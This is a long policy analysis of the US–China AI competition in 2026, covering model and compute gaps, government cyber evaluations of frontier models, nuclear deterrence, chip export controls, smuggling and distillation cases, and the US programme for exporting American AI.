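Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, cast doubt on these estimates for a while. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose, it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the model-rating site Arena, used to say that such models were six to nine months behind. The Chinese news site 观察者网, citing the American press, reported in *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026) that he now thought the gap might be two or three months.

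A week later the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step sequence that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. K3 was close to the frontier in everyday coding but well behind it in cyberattacks, the skill that governments worry about most.

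Nearly all these figures measure how long ago American models stood where Chinese models stand now. Anyone planning to exploit a lead needs to estimate how long the rival will take to reach today's American best. scaling01 extends the trend lines and expects Chinese models to match Claude Mythos Preview by about March 2027. That would be 11 months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners in April 2026, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. The estimate depends on the trends continuing, and public comparisons leave out whatever the American companies haven't released.

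The compute lead is much larger. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, produces 4 per cent as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. This gap is far wider than Wang's seven to one, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's covers new chips from one company on each side, whereas a country's total capacity includes older and foreign chips.

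Adoption is harder to measure, and China may have the advantage. According to Wang's figures in Freedom Frequency, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added about 200. Beijing also has a policy of putting AI into manufacturing. Wang used to think these strengths would win in the long run, but he changed his mind as the compute gap widened. He now expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to competing.

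China's talent is also widely spread. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) lists more than a dozen Chinese companies with their own models, including the food-delivery company Meituan, and points out that one or two failures would not remove China from the frontier. Supporters of the strategy could fairly respond that dozens of companies are dividing a small supply of chips.

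### How a few months could become dominance

A lead in AI models can become coercive power because the models speed up AI research. A company uses its best model to write code, design experiments and train a successor, and a better model does this work faster. The experiments need chips, so a company with more compute can try more ideas. Anthropic argues that a compute advantage therefore produces better algorithms, and then a durable lead in AI. The leader could then use millions of AI workers to improve chips, weapons and medicines until its rival could no longer compete economically or militarily.

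Along this route, a lead can become more important even if it stays the same number of months. If some measure of AI ability doubles every *d* months, a developer with a lead of *T* months is ahead by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*). The length of software task that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need, has been doubling about every four months, according to scaling01. At that rate, a six-month lead is a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If AI researchers cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would be a factor of 2^6, or 64. Supporters are therefore neither reassured nor much discouraged to hear that the gap is only a few months.

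Whether the doubling time would shrink like that is disputed, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the condition in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their account, each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software *r* times, so *r* = 2 means two doublings. Once AI does the research, more efficient software also means more research effort. Progress then speeds up if *r* is above 1, even on a fixed stock of chips, and slows down if *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson thought a value above 1 plausible but uncertain. Even then, the lead would be decisive only if the follower could not easily copy the leader's advances.

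If the loop were already strong, the American lead should be widening. The evidence up to the summer of 2026 is mixed. UK AISI found that open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind in cyber through most of 2025, so the gap there had narrowed. But in April 2026 it saw some of the largest jumps since its testing began, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warns that its results can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match them. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic's models have been gaining 25 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot, but Anthropic's rate falls to 18 if Mythos Preview is excluded.

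### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, Anthropic published the fullest recent case for making this advantage last. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants governments to restrict, so its forecasts should be read with care, though that doesn't make them wrong. It expects AI on the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028 and describes two scenarios for that year.

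In the hoped-for scenario, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from learning from American models' outputs. In 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. All the frontier companies are American, most of the world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese suppliers sell abroad mainly to a few autocracies. Government and private security teams have used AI to push Chinese hackers out of important networks. The lead attracts allies, who strengthen it by enlarging the market for American AI and helping to set its rules.

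In the other scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or relaxed the controls. Chinese models are still a few months behind, but China has deployed them faster across its economy and armed forces. Its hackers have gained further access to critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across much of the developing world, using older chips and models that are cheap and good enough. Democracies developed the technology first but, in Anthropic's account, have gained no security advantage from it.

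So by Anthropic's own reasoning, a model lead of the present size is not decisive. Anthropic accordingly divides the contest into four fronts:

- intelligence, meaning which countries develop the most capable models;
- domestic adoption in business and government;
- global distribution, meaning whose chips and models the world economy runs on;
- resilience, meaning which countries stay politically stable while AI transforms their economies.

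It considers intelligence the most important, because it expects new abilities to drive the other changes, and it says little about resilience.

Anthropic also objects to calling the contest a race, since that suggests a finish line after which one side has won, and it expects a continuing struggle for advantage. This is in tension with a strategy that ends in an "eternal 1991", but a contest without a finish line could still produce a decisive lead in two ways. The lead could keep growing, or the leader could use a temporary lead to obtain something that outlasts it, such as a treaty or an alliance that the rival can't break.

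A temporary lead has failed to be decisive before. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949, about twice as long as the 24 months at the top of Anthropic's range. In that time the Soviet Union tightened its control over eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb. The United States had few bombs at first and little wish to use them on a recent ally. Supporters of the strategy can reply that AI advances faster than bomb production did. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a lead of 12 to 24 months would let the leader's AI complete tasks 8 to 64 times as long. Even so, Anthropic expects its better scenario to bring deterrence and "significant leverage" over Beijing, which is less than the power to dictate terms.

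### What first access to a cyberweapon achieved

The closest thing so far to a trial of the strategy began in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and combine them into an attack on its own. For a time, no Chinese company had anything like it. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on the exploit test CAISI used, while the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which came out two months later, scored 21 per cent.

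Anthropic gave the model to selected partners, and the clearest results were defensive. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A Chinese security analyst whom Anthropic quotes compared the situation to sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Yet there is no public sign that Beijing conceded anything as a result. This is partly because a private company controlled the model and chose to use it for defense. But hacking is also poorly suited to coercion. A government must either name the system it can break, which prompts the owner to repair it, or make a vague threat. Secret access is more useful for spying, or for sabotage at the start of a war.

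The advantage also began to shrink soon. Three months after the release of Mythos Preview, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one try out of ten. The network was small and had no active defenders. K3 was also much less reliable than the best American models, but Moonshot was about to let anyone download it.

Anthropic draws a different lesson, which is that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws. That is plausible and a good reason not to fall behind. But it doesn't show that being ahead lets a country impose terms, because attacking unprepared networks and securing a political settlement place very different demands on a weapon.

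On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods, and they saw no immediate threat. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery after a briefing from the Americans. According to the Financial Times, the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard common in online finance.

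A secret way to break a rival's codes is one of the few scientific leads that have translated directly into power. Britain and its allies read German messages for much of the Second World War, which helped them greatly because the Germans kept trusting their cipher machines. A state can also record encrypted traffic now and decode it years later. If the new weaknesses are serious enough, the American government may have had this kind of advantage for some time before the announcement.

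The lead started to shrink once the companies disclosed their discoveries. Rivals now know that there are weaknesses to find, and they can switch to newer methods, since the US post-quantum standards that the companies consider unaffected are public. The two companies also found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third developer with a similarly strong model could do the same. To use such a discovery for coercion, a government would have had to keep it secret from its own country's banks and hospitals, leaving them exposed. The companies and the US government have so far chosen defense. On 2 December, the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards.

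### Submarines, missiles and the limits of a lead

Nuclear weapons let a state refuse ruinous demands that it might otherwise have to accept. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 warheads in January 2025. China keeps them on submarines and mobile launchers as well as in silos. To overcome this deterrent, the coalition would have to be confident that it could destroy nearly all of the warheads before launch and stop the rest in flight.

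An example with invented numbers shows how confident an attacker would need to be in its weapons and defences. Suppose 300 Chinese warheads can reach the United States and a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of them, leaving 15. If a missile defence has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, the chance that it stops all 15 is 0.95^15, or about 46 per cent, so the United States would more likely than not lose at least one city. If the chance of stopping each warhead is 80 per cent, the chance of stopping all 15 falls below 4 per cent.

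Amodei thinks powerful AI might change these odds. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined this possibility in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Foreign Affairs, August 2025). AI might track submarines and mobile launchers, disable the links leaders use to order a strike, or greatly improve missile defences. They conclude that deterrence would probably survive, because physical obstacles would remain and the threatened state could adapt. They also worry that states will fear a breakthrough even if none comes, and build more weapons in response.

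Submarines illustrate the physical obstacles to a decisive lead. Seawater absorbs radar and light, so hunters mostly listen, and a distant microphone may pick up nothing from a quiet submarine in a noisy ocean. AI can extract a faint signal from recordings, but it can't recover one that never reached a sensor. Somebody would still have to build sensors and place them over a vast area, where the other side can see, jam or cut them. China's submarines are easier to target than America's because they are fewer and noisier. But their newer missiles have enough range for them to stay closer to home, where the Chinese navy can guard them.

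Missile defence is limited by cost as well as physics. Better software can help to tell a warhead from a decoy, but each intercept still uses up an interceptor, and an opponent can add warheads or decoys. An AI attack on China's command system would avoid some of these problems, but it would have to work the first time, against a system nobody had been able to practise on. A president would have to risk American cities on a prediction that it would succeed.

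RAND researchers have been more open than Winter-Levy and Lalwani to the idea that AI could upset deterrence. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn drew on workshops with nuclear and AI specialists and concluded that this could happen by 2040. They thought much of the danger came from what a state believes about its rival's AI, so even a system that works badly can cause a crisis. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist later argued that AI would also help the side trying to hide, by producing decoys and misleading data on a large scale.

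An AI lead would still have some value against a nuclear power. Nuclear threats are credible in defence of a country's survival, but much less credible over a trade rule or a shipping lane. A coalition with much better drones, cyber tools and intelligence might therefore get its way on limited questions, or convince Beijing that an invasion of Taiwan would fail. Nuclear weapons protect best against the entente strategy's most far-reaching demands, which affect the Communist Party's hold on power.

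### Jeffrey Ding and the slow spread of technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that national power comes mainly from being first with an invention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the technologies that matter most are general-purpose ones such as electricity, and that the advantage goes to the country that spreads them through its whole economy over decades. He contrasts this with the familiar account of how technology changes the ranking of states, in which a country pulls ahead by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits.

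Ding's cases are the three industrial revolutions. Around 1900 Germany led in much of the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers adopted in one industry after another. Japan led in important parts of electronics in the 1980s and many people expected it to overtake the United States, but American businesses made broader use of computers. The countries that did well had schools and professional bodies that produced large numbers of ordinary engineers and connected them with industry. Ding calls this skill infrastructure, and a few brilliant laboratories could not replace it.

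Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the same reasoning to the military in *Engines of Power* (2023), using electricity as their historical example. Armed forces took decades to learn what to use electricity for. Bauschard makes the same point about AI-guided drones, which require minerals, factories, trained units and transport that a better model does not supply. Anthropic's claim that a regime could field a new AI ability in "weeks, not years" is therefore believable for finding software flaws, but much less so for a fleet of aircraft.

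Ding's theory does not necessarily favour China. In earlier work he found China much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and concluded that people who look mainly at its inventions overrate its prospects. Wang is more impressed by Beijing's efforts to integrate AI into the economy. They could both be right if Beijing is working hard to fix a real weakness.

Supporters of the race reply that AI will break the historical pattern. AI that matches human experts could do much of the work of redesigning a factory and training its workers, which electricity could not. It could read a company's documents, rewrite its software and advise its staff, and a new copy would need no schooling. A shortage of ordinary engineers slowed the spread of earlier technologies, but the spread of AI would then be limited by a shortage of chips. If AI also improves itself, a country that waits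 to adopt the second-best model may find that the best one is by then far better.

A state with expert-level AI could plausibly reorganise work that consists of information, such as hacking, code-breaking or chip design, within months. But much of what makes a country powerful is physical or depends on permission. Power stations take years to build, generals and regulators have to trust a system before they rely on it, and factories need machines as well as plans. AI could speed up many of these things, though probably by different amounts, and the slowest would limit how fast the rest could progress.

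The compute lead may matter more than the model lead under either theory. A country needs chips to train a better model, and it needs far more of them to run millions of copies in its offices, laboratories and armed forces. If Wang's ratio is about right, the United States could run roughly seven times as many copies of a model of a given size as China, even if the two countries' best models were equally good.

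## Keeping rivals short of chips and models

America's lead in compute is partly due to government policy. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China any AI chip at least as good as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, and until recently it refused nearly all applications. A ban on finished chips would achieve little if China could make equally good ones itself, so the controls also cover the factories, machines and memory needed to make them. Supporters of the entente strategy want to tighten these controls and to protect AI models too, because a rival can copy part of a model's ability just by asking it enough questions.

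### Logic, memory and the machines behind them

China is short of both main parts of an AI chip. These are the logic die, which does the calculating, and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, which deliver data fast enough to keep the die busy.

Huawei can design a logic die but needs a factory to make it. The controls forbid TSMC to do so, but McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC still made nearly three million dies for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024. That leaves SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which has no extreme ultraviolet machines because the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. SMIC uses older machines and gets finer patterns by exposing each layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process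 used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and expects a gap of about two to one through 2030.

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory. They stack thin memory dies and join them to the processor with thousands of tiny connections, which China's CXMT is only starting to do in quantity. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks before American controls on this memory took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million AI chips it thinks Huawei will make this year, only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and half use a slower kind.

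The United States can't enforce this alone, because the key suppliers answer to other governments. Since 2022 it has worked with other countries, in particular the Netherlands and Japan, to restrict chipmaking equipment, as American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* recounts. Any supplier that kept selling to China while the others stopped would have that market to itself, so each government has to trust the others to maintain their restrictions. The machines also need regular servicing and spare parts, and Anthropic wants the allies to cut off more of both.

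### Smuggled servers

The largest smuggling case so far involves servers from Supermicro, an American manufacturer. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment, which alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. A shipping company then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To fool inspectors, the conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move the serial-number stickers.

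The intermediary bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, a figure often mistaken for the amount smuggled. Prosecutors give a firm figure only for a few weeks in the spring of 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one defendant, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 and that Supermicro's co-founder denies the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant. A week before Sun's plea, prosecutors charged a California man with sending another $300 million worth of servers to China.

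Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much AI computing power has been smuggled into China, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. One method adds up the chips that indictments and journalists had reported as diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Another multiplies the number of dealers on China's grey market by the amount each might sell. Combining the two gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of all China's AI compute. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000, which is still a substantial amount, to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

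### Rented chips and copied models

For years, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them in. American law covered the sale of chips but generally not their remote use, so a developer in Beijing could train a model on the latest Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* describes a smaller case, in which the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre.

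*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that some 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 are available to rent. If smuggled chips are a third of China's stock, as Epoch AI believes, the whole stock is about 2 million. Access to even a modest share of the chips available to rent could therefore matter more than smuggling.

Distillation needs even fewer chips. A developer sends a leading model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model learns from worked solutions that the leading model's developer had to find by expensive trial and error. American companies don't allow this and try to block Chinese customers, so the copiers spread their questions over thousands of fraudulent accounts to look like ordinary users.

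In July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said the company was closing accounts involved in distillation "on the order of millions of accounts per week". He put the American lead at six to nine months and thought it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Anthropic is a victim of distillation and is lobbying for laws against it, and Chhabra's estimate of the lead without distillation can't be checked against observation.

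### Enforcement at the end of 2026

Congress and the administration have both moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented chips. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its own rule, which took effect on the 19th. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American-owned company.

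The rule's effect will depend largely on how "significant" is defined and on whether data-centre operators can identify their customers. A customer willing to stage dummy servers would presumably also set up a shell company to hide its identity. The rule's origin also raises doubts about who is in charge of the controls. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) had never seen that happen before.

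On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had not acknowledged this before. His admission confirms that smuggling happens but doesn't indicate how much. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that, by the committees' count, he had said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times in an earlier private interview with House investigators.

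The senators who questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were harder on the government than the headlines suggested. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, complains that Chinese developers use chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asks why the government let Huang's sales continue. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

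Action against distillation is at an earlier stage. The White House has published a memo on it, and by May the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that distillation attacks are illegal and to let American companies share information about them. Such a law would help against intermediaries in the United States, but a company in Hangzhou has little to fear from an American court unless it wants American customers or suppliers.

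### How much the controls have achieved

Anthropic's claim that Huawei will make 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027, comes from McGuire's December 2025 analysis. He multiplied the performance of each company's announced chips by the number it might make. Those percentages are from his generous case for Huawei, in which it makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. His median case halves Huawei's chip production, which lowers its computing power to 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2027.

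Epoch AI reached a similar result for 2026 by estimating how many chips Huawei could make with its memory supplies, including stockpiled and smuggled memory. Both estimates compare only two companies, leaving out other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, has compared the two countries instead.

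| Estimate by | What it compares | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Huawei's output with Nvidia's | Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027 | 4%, then 2% |
| Epoch AI | Huawei's output with Nvidia's, 2026 | Huawei makes 1.5 million chips | Under 4% |
| Institute for Progress | US and Chinese shares of compute made in 2026 | No exports to China and no smuggling | US has 21 to 49 times as much |
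| Institute for Progress | The same | Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 | US has 1.2 to 6.7 times as much |
| Study cited by Anthropic | US compute with that of China's AI sector | Washington tightens its restrictions | US has about 11 times as much |

Anthropic attributes the last figure only to "one study". The figure is lower than the Institute for Progress's estimate of 21 to 49 times, perhaps because it includes chips China already has, while the institute counts only a year's new production.

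These figures show that China is short of compute, but not how much of the shortage is due to the controls. Before the controls, China accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100-equivalents. As a rough comparison, if China could still buy a fifth of that, it would get about 4.6 million, while Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, to make 880,000. The controls may therefore be depriving China of several times as much computing power as Huawei can produce, before counting the chips it smuggles or rents.

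Chinese executives say that the chip shortage hurts. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive has said the company's problem is the bans on advanced chips and was never money. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting the restricted chips "huge, really huge". Such remarks can be excuses for lagging behind, but they are more believable because anyone who wanted Washington to lift the controls would do better to call them useless, as Chinese officials and state media do.

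However, China's best models are only months behind. The controls have held back the country's computing power far more than its models.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China. The H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip the US government had previously allowed, though it is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The administration was partly worried that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. The argument was that if China was going to have good chips anyway, it was better for its developers to buy American ones and keep writing software for them. Nvidia makes a similar argument, and a spokesperson told The Wire China that China's ability to produce competitive AI systems at home "is a fact".

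McGuire replied that Huawei was falling further behind. He calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce in any year until 2028 or 2029. The rule that followed in January allowed fewer chips, under case-by-case licences. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that these licences could cover up to a million chips, about four times China's own production for the year. That would put Chinese production at roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of what Epoch AI expects from Huawei alone. Estimates of Chinese output are evidently still rough, but a million H200s would be a big addition under any of them.

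The chips mostly didn't arrive, and shipments stalled while Beijing steered companies towards domestic hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. By May 2026 Huang was saying that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, Forkast reported. McGuire had interpreted an earlier Chinese refusal of the H20 as a bargaining tactic to get better chips. That now looks less likely, because Beijing has been offered a better chip and still holds back, while Chinese companies go on smuggling and renting chips. The government seems to want independence from American suppliers more than the companies do.

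### Do the controls defeat themselves?

Critics of denial argue that it gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Forkast cites a Bernstein Research projection that Chinese-made chips will rise from 17 per cent of the domestic market in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2027, and that Chinese capacity will exceed demand in 2028.

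A rising market share can mislead, however. If Nvidia sold nothing to China, Chinese chipmakers' share would approach 100 per cent without Huawei making any more chips. Anthropic adds that Beijing was spending heavily on self-sufficiency years before the controls, under the Made in China 2025 plan and a state chip fund. Beijing kept favouring domestic chips even when the H200 was on offer, which supports this reply.

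Customers may still help Huawei improve in ways that subsidies can't. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI developers have spent years finding its faults, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could now do the same for Huawei. But when DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia's.

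A shortage of chips also pushes developers to do more with each one, which may leave China with more efficient methods. Anthropic answers that efficient methods multiply the value of compute rather than replace it, and that finding them takes compute too. When Chinese companies publish their methods, American developers can use them on far more hardware. But efficiency still lets developers do more with a fixed stock of chips, so a control that is tight enough today may not be in two years.

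Restricting sales to China costs some American companies more than others. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips when the Institute for Progress argued against delivering them. McGuire says Nvidia can hardly keep up with demand elsewhere, so it can sell most of what China doesn't buy. Chip equipment makers have fewer alternative customers, since few companies build advanced chip factories.

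The strength of the backfire argument depends largely on when powerful AI arrives. Epoch AI expects the supply of Chinese memory to grow quickly towards 2030, and in an optimistic scenario Huawei's output that year reaches 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's projected output for 2028. If powerful AI arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects, a stronger Huawei in the 2030s is a minor drawback compared with a lead at the critical moment. If it takes until 2040, the coalition may have used up its advantage early and helped to create a competitor that it can no longer cut off.

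### How long is the real lead?

Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute but can copy part of each new model's ability within months. McGuire writes that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in ln 10 / ln 4.2, or about 1.6 years. An equally skilled rival that always had a tenth of the compute would therefore be about 19 months behind without copying. This unaided lead is *L*.

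Now let the rival copy. Suppose it takes *d* months from a model's release to learn from it, and that copying closes a fraction *f* of the distance between the rival's own level and the model it copies. A perfect copier would be *d* months behind. A partial one ends up in between, and the real lead is

lead = (1 − *f*) × *L* + *f* × *d*.

| Invented assumptions | *L* | *f* | *d* | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
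| No copying | 19 | 0 | – | 19 months |
| Copying closes half the distance | 19 | 0.5 | 4 | 12 months |
| Copying closes three-quarters | 19 | 0.75 | 4 | 8 months |
| As above, but the rival has a twentieth of the compute | 25 | 0.75 | 4 | 9 months |
| As above, with a tenth of the compute and half as much copying | 19 | 0.375 | 4 | 13 months |
| Three-quarters copied, but release comes six months later | 19 | 0.75 | 10 | 12 months |

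Chhabra's figures fit the same formula. If the lead would be 15 months without distillation and is 7.5 months with it, and copying takes four months, then *f* is about two-thirds. The formula leaves out that distillation itself needs chips, so tighter controls should also reduce *f*, and that smuggling and renting chips shorten *L*. It also treats every ability as equally easy to copy, though some may hardly show in a model's answers.

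If copying closes three-quarters of the distance, halving the rival's compute adds only about one month to the lead, while halving copying adds nearly six. Keeping each model private for six months adds more than four months, but the developer gives up half a year of sales that would help pay for its next chips.

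## The US policy of winning the AI race and exporting American AI

The Trump administration has kept most of the chip controls on China, but it measures success mainly by how much of the world uses American AI. As in the entente strategy, the administration treats AI as a contest with China and offers American technology to other countries. But Amodei would offer the technology in exchange for help in promoting democracy, while the administration is mostly satisfied if other countries buy it.

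### What four documents mean by winning

On 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on American leadership in AI. He had already revoked Joe Biden's main AI order, which required developers of the largest models to share safety-test results with the government. The new order committed the United States to sustaining and enhancing its "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Agencies had to find and undo anything they had done under Biden's order that conflicted with this policy, and Trump's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. The order contains nothing about democracy abroad or the danger that people might lose control of AI.

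The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 and headed "Winning the Race", opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Its signatories, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, compare this to the space race, but they don't name a finish line equivalent to the moon landing. They expect whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" to set the world's standards and to gain economically and militarily. Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, said more plainly that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack" (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). An AI stack is all the layers of an AI service, from chips and data centres to models and applications.

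Most of the plan's roughly 90 recommendations concern domestic policy, such as cutting regulation and speeding up permits for data centres. Abroad, the White House wants to export the full AI stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", because it expects countries the United States doesn't supply to turn to its rivals. It also wants to check where advanced chips end up and to extend export controls to the components of chipmaking machines. Allies that sell China what the United States won't could face secondary tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology.

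On the day the plan appeared, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which created a programme to export American AI. Biden had relied more on restricting exports. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, his last major step was the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which would have limited access to computing power around the world and which angered allies. The Trump administration dropped the framework that May without ever having enforced it.

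The National Security Strategy of December 2025 gives few instructions about AI, but it places the export drive within a wider foreign policy. In it, Trump says he wants American technology and standards in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing to drive the world forward. He also wants good commercial relations with other countries without imposing democratic change on them, and he promises to stop hectoring the Gulf monarchies about how they govern. He rejects global domination as an American ambition, which is compatible with the goal of global dominance in AI that his advisers had set less than five months earlier if dominance there means market share.

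None of the four documents explains what the United States would do with a decisive lead. They propose no terms for China and no final settlement.

### How the export programme works

Under the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), the text of Trump's July order, groups of companies propose packages and the Commerce Department chooses which ones to support. Each package has to cover five layers:

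- hardware such as chips and servers, together with storage, networking and cloud services;
- systems for preparing and labelling data;
- AI models;
- security for those models;
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming.

Commerce set out the detailed conditions in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A consortium can have any number of members and any legal form, but an American company without a foreign parent must lead it. Commerce presumes that the hardware serves the national interest if at least 51 per cent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. This is hard to meet because the best chips come from Taiwan and most of their memory from South Korea, but Commerce can waive it. Americans must also own at least 51 per cent of the company behind the AI model. In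 exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its own country.

Companies can apply before they have a customer. The Commerce Department lists the successful packages, and American diplomats offer them to foreign governments and businesses.

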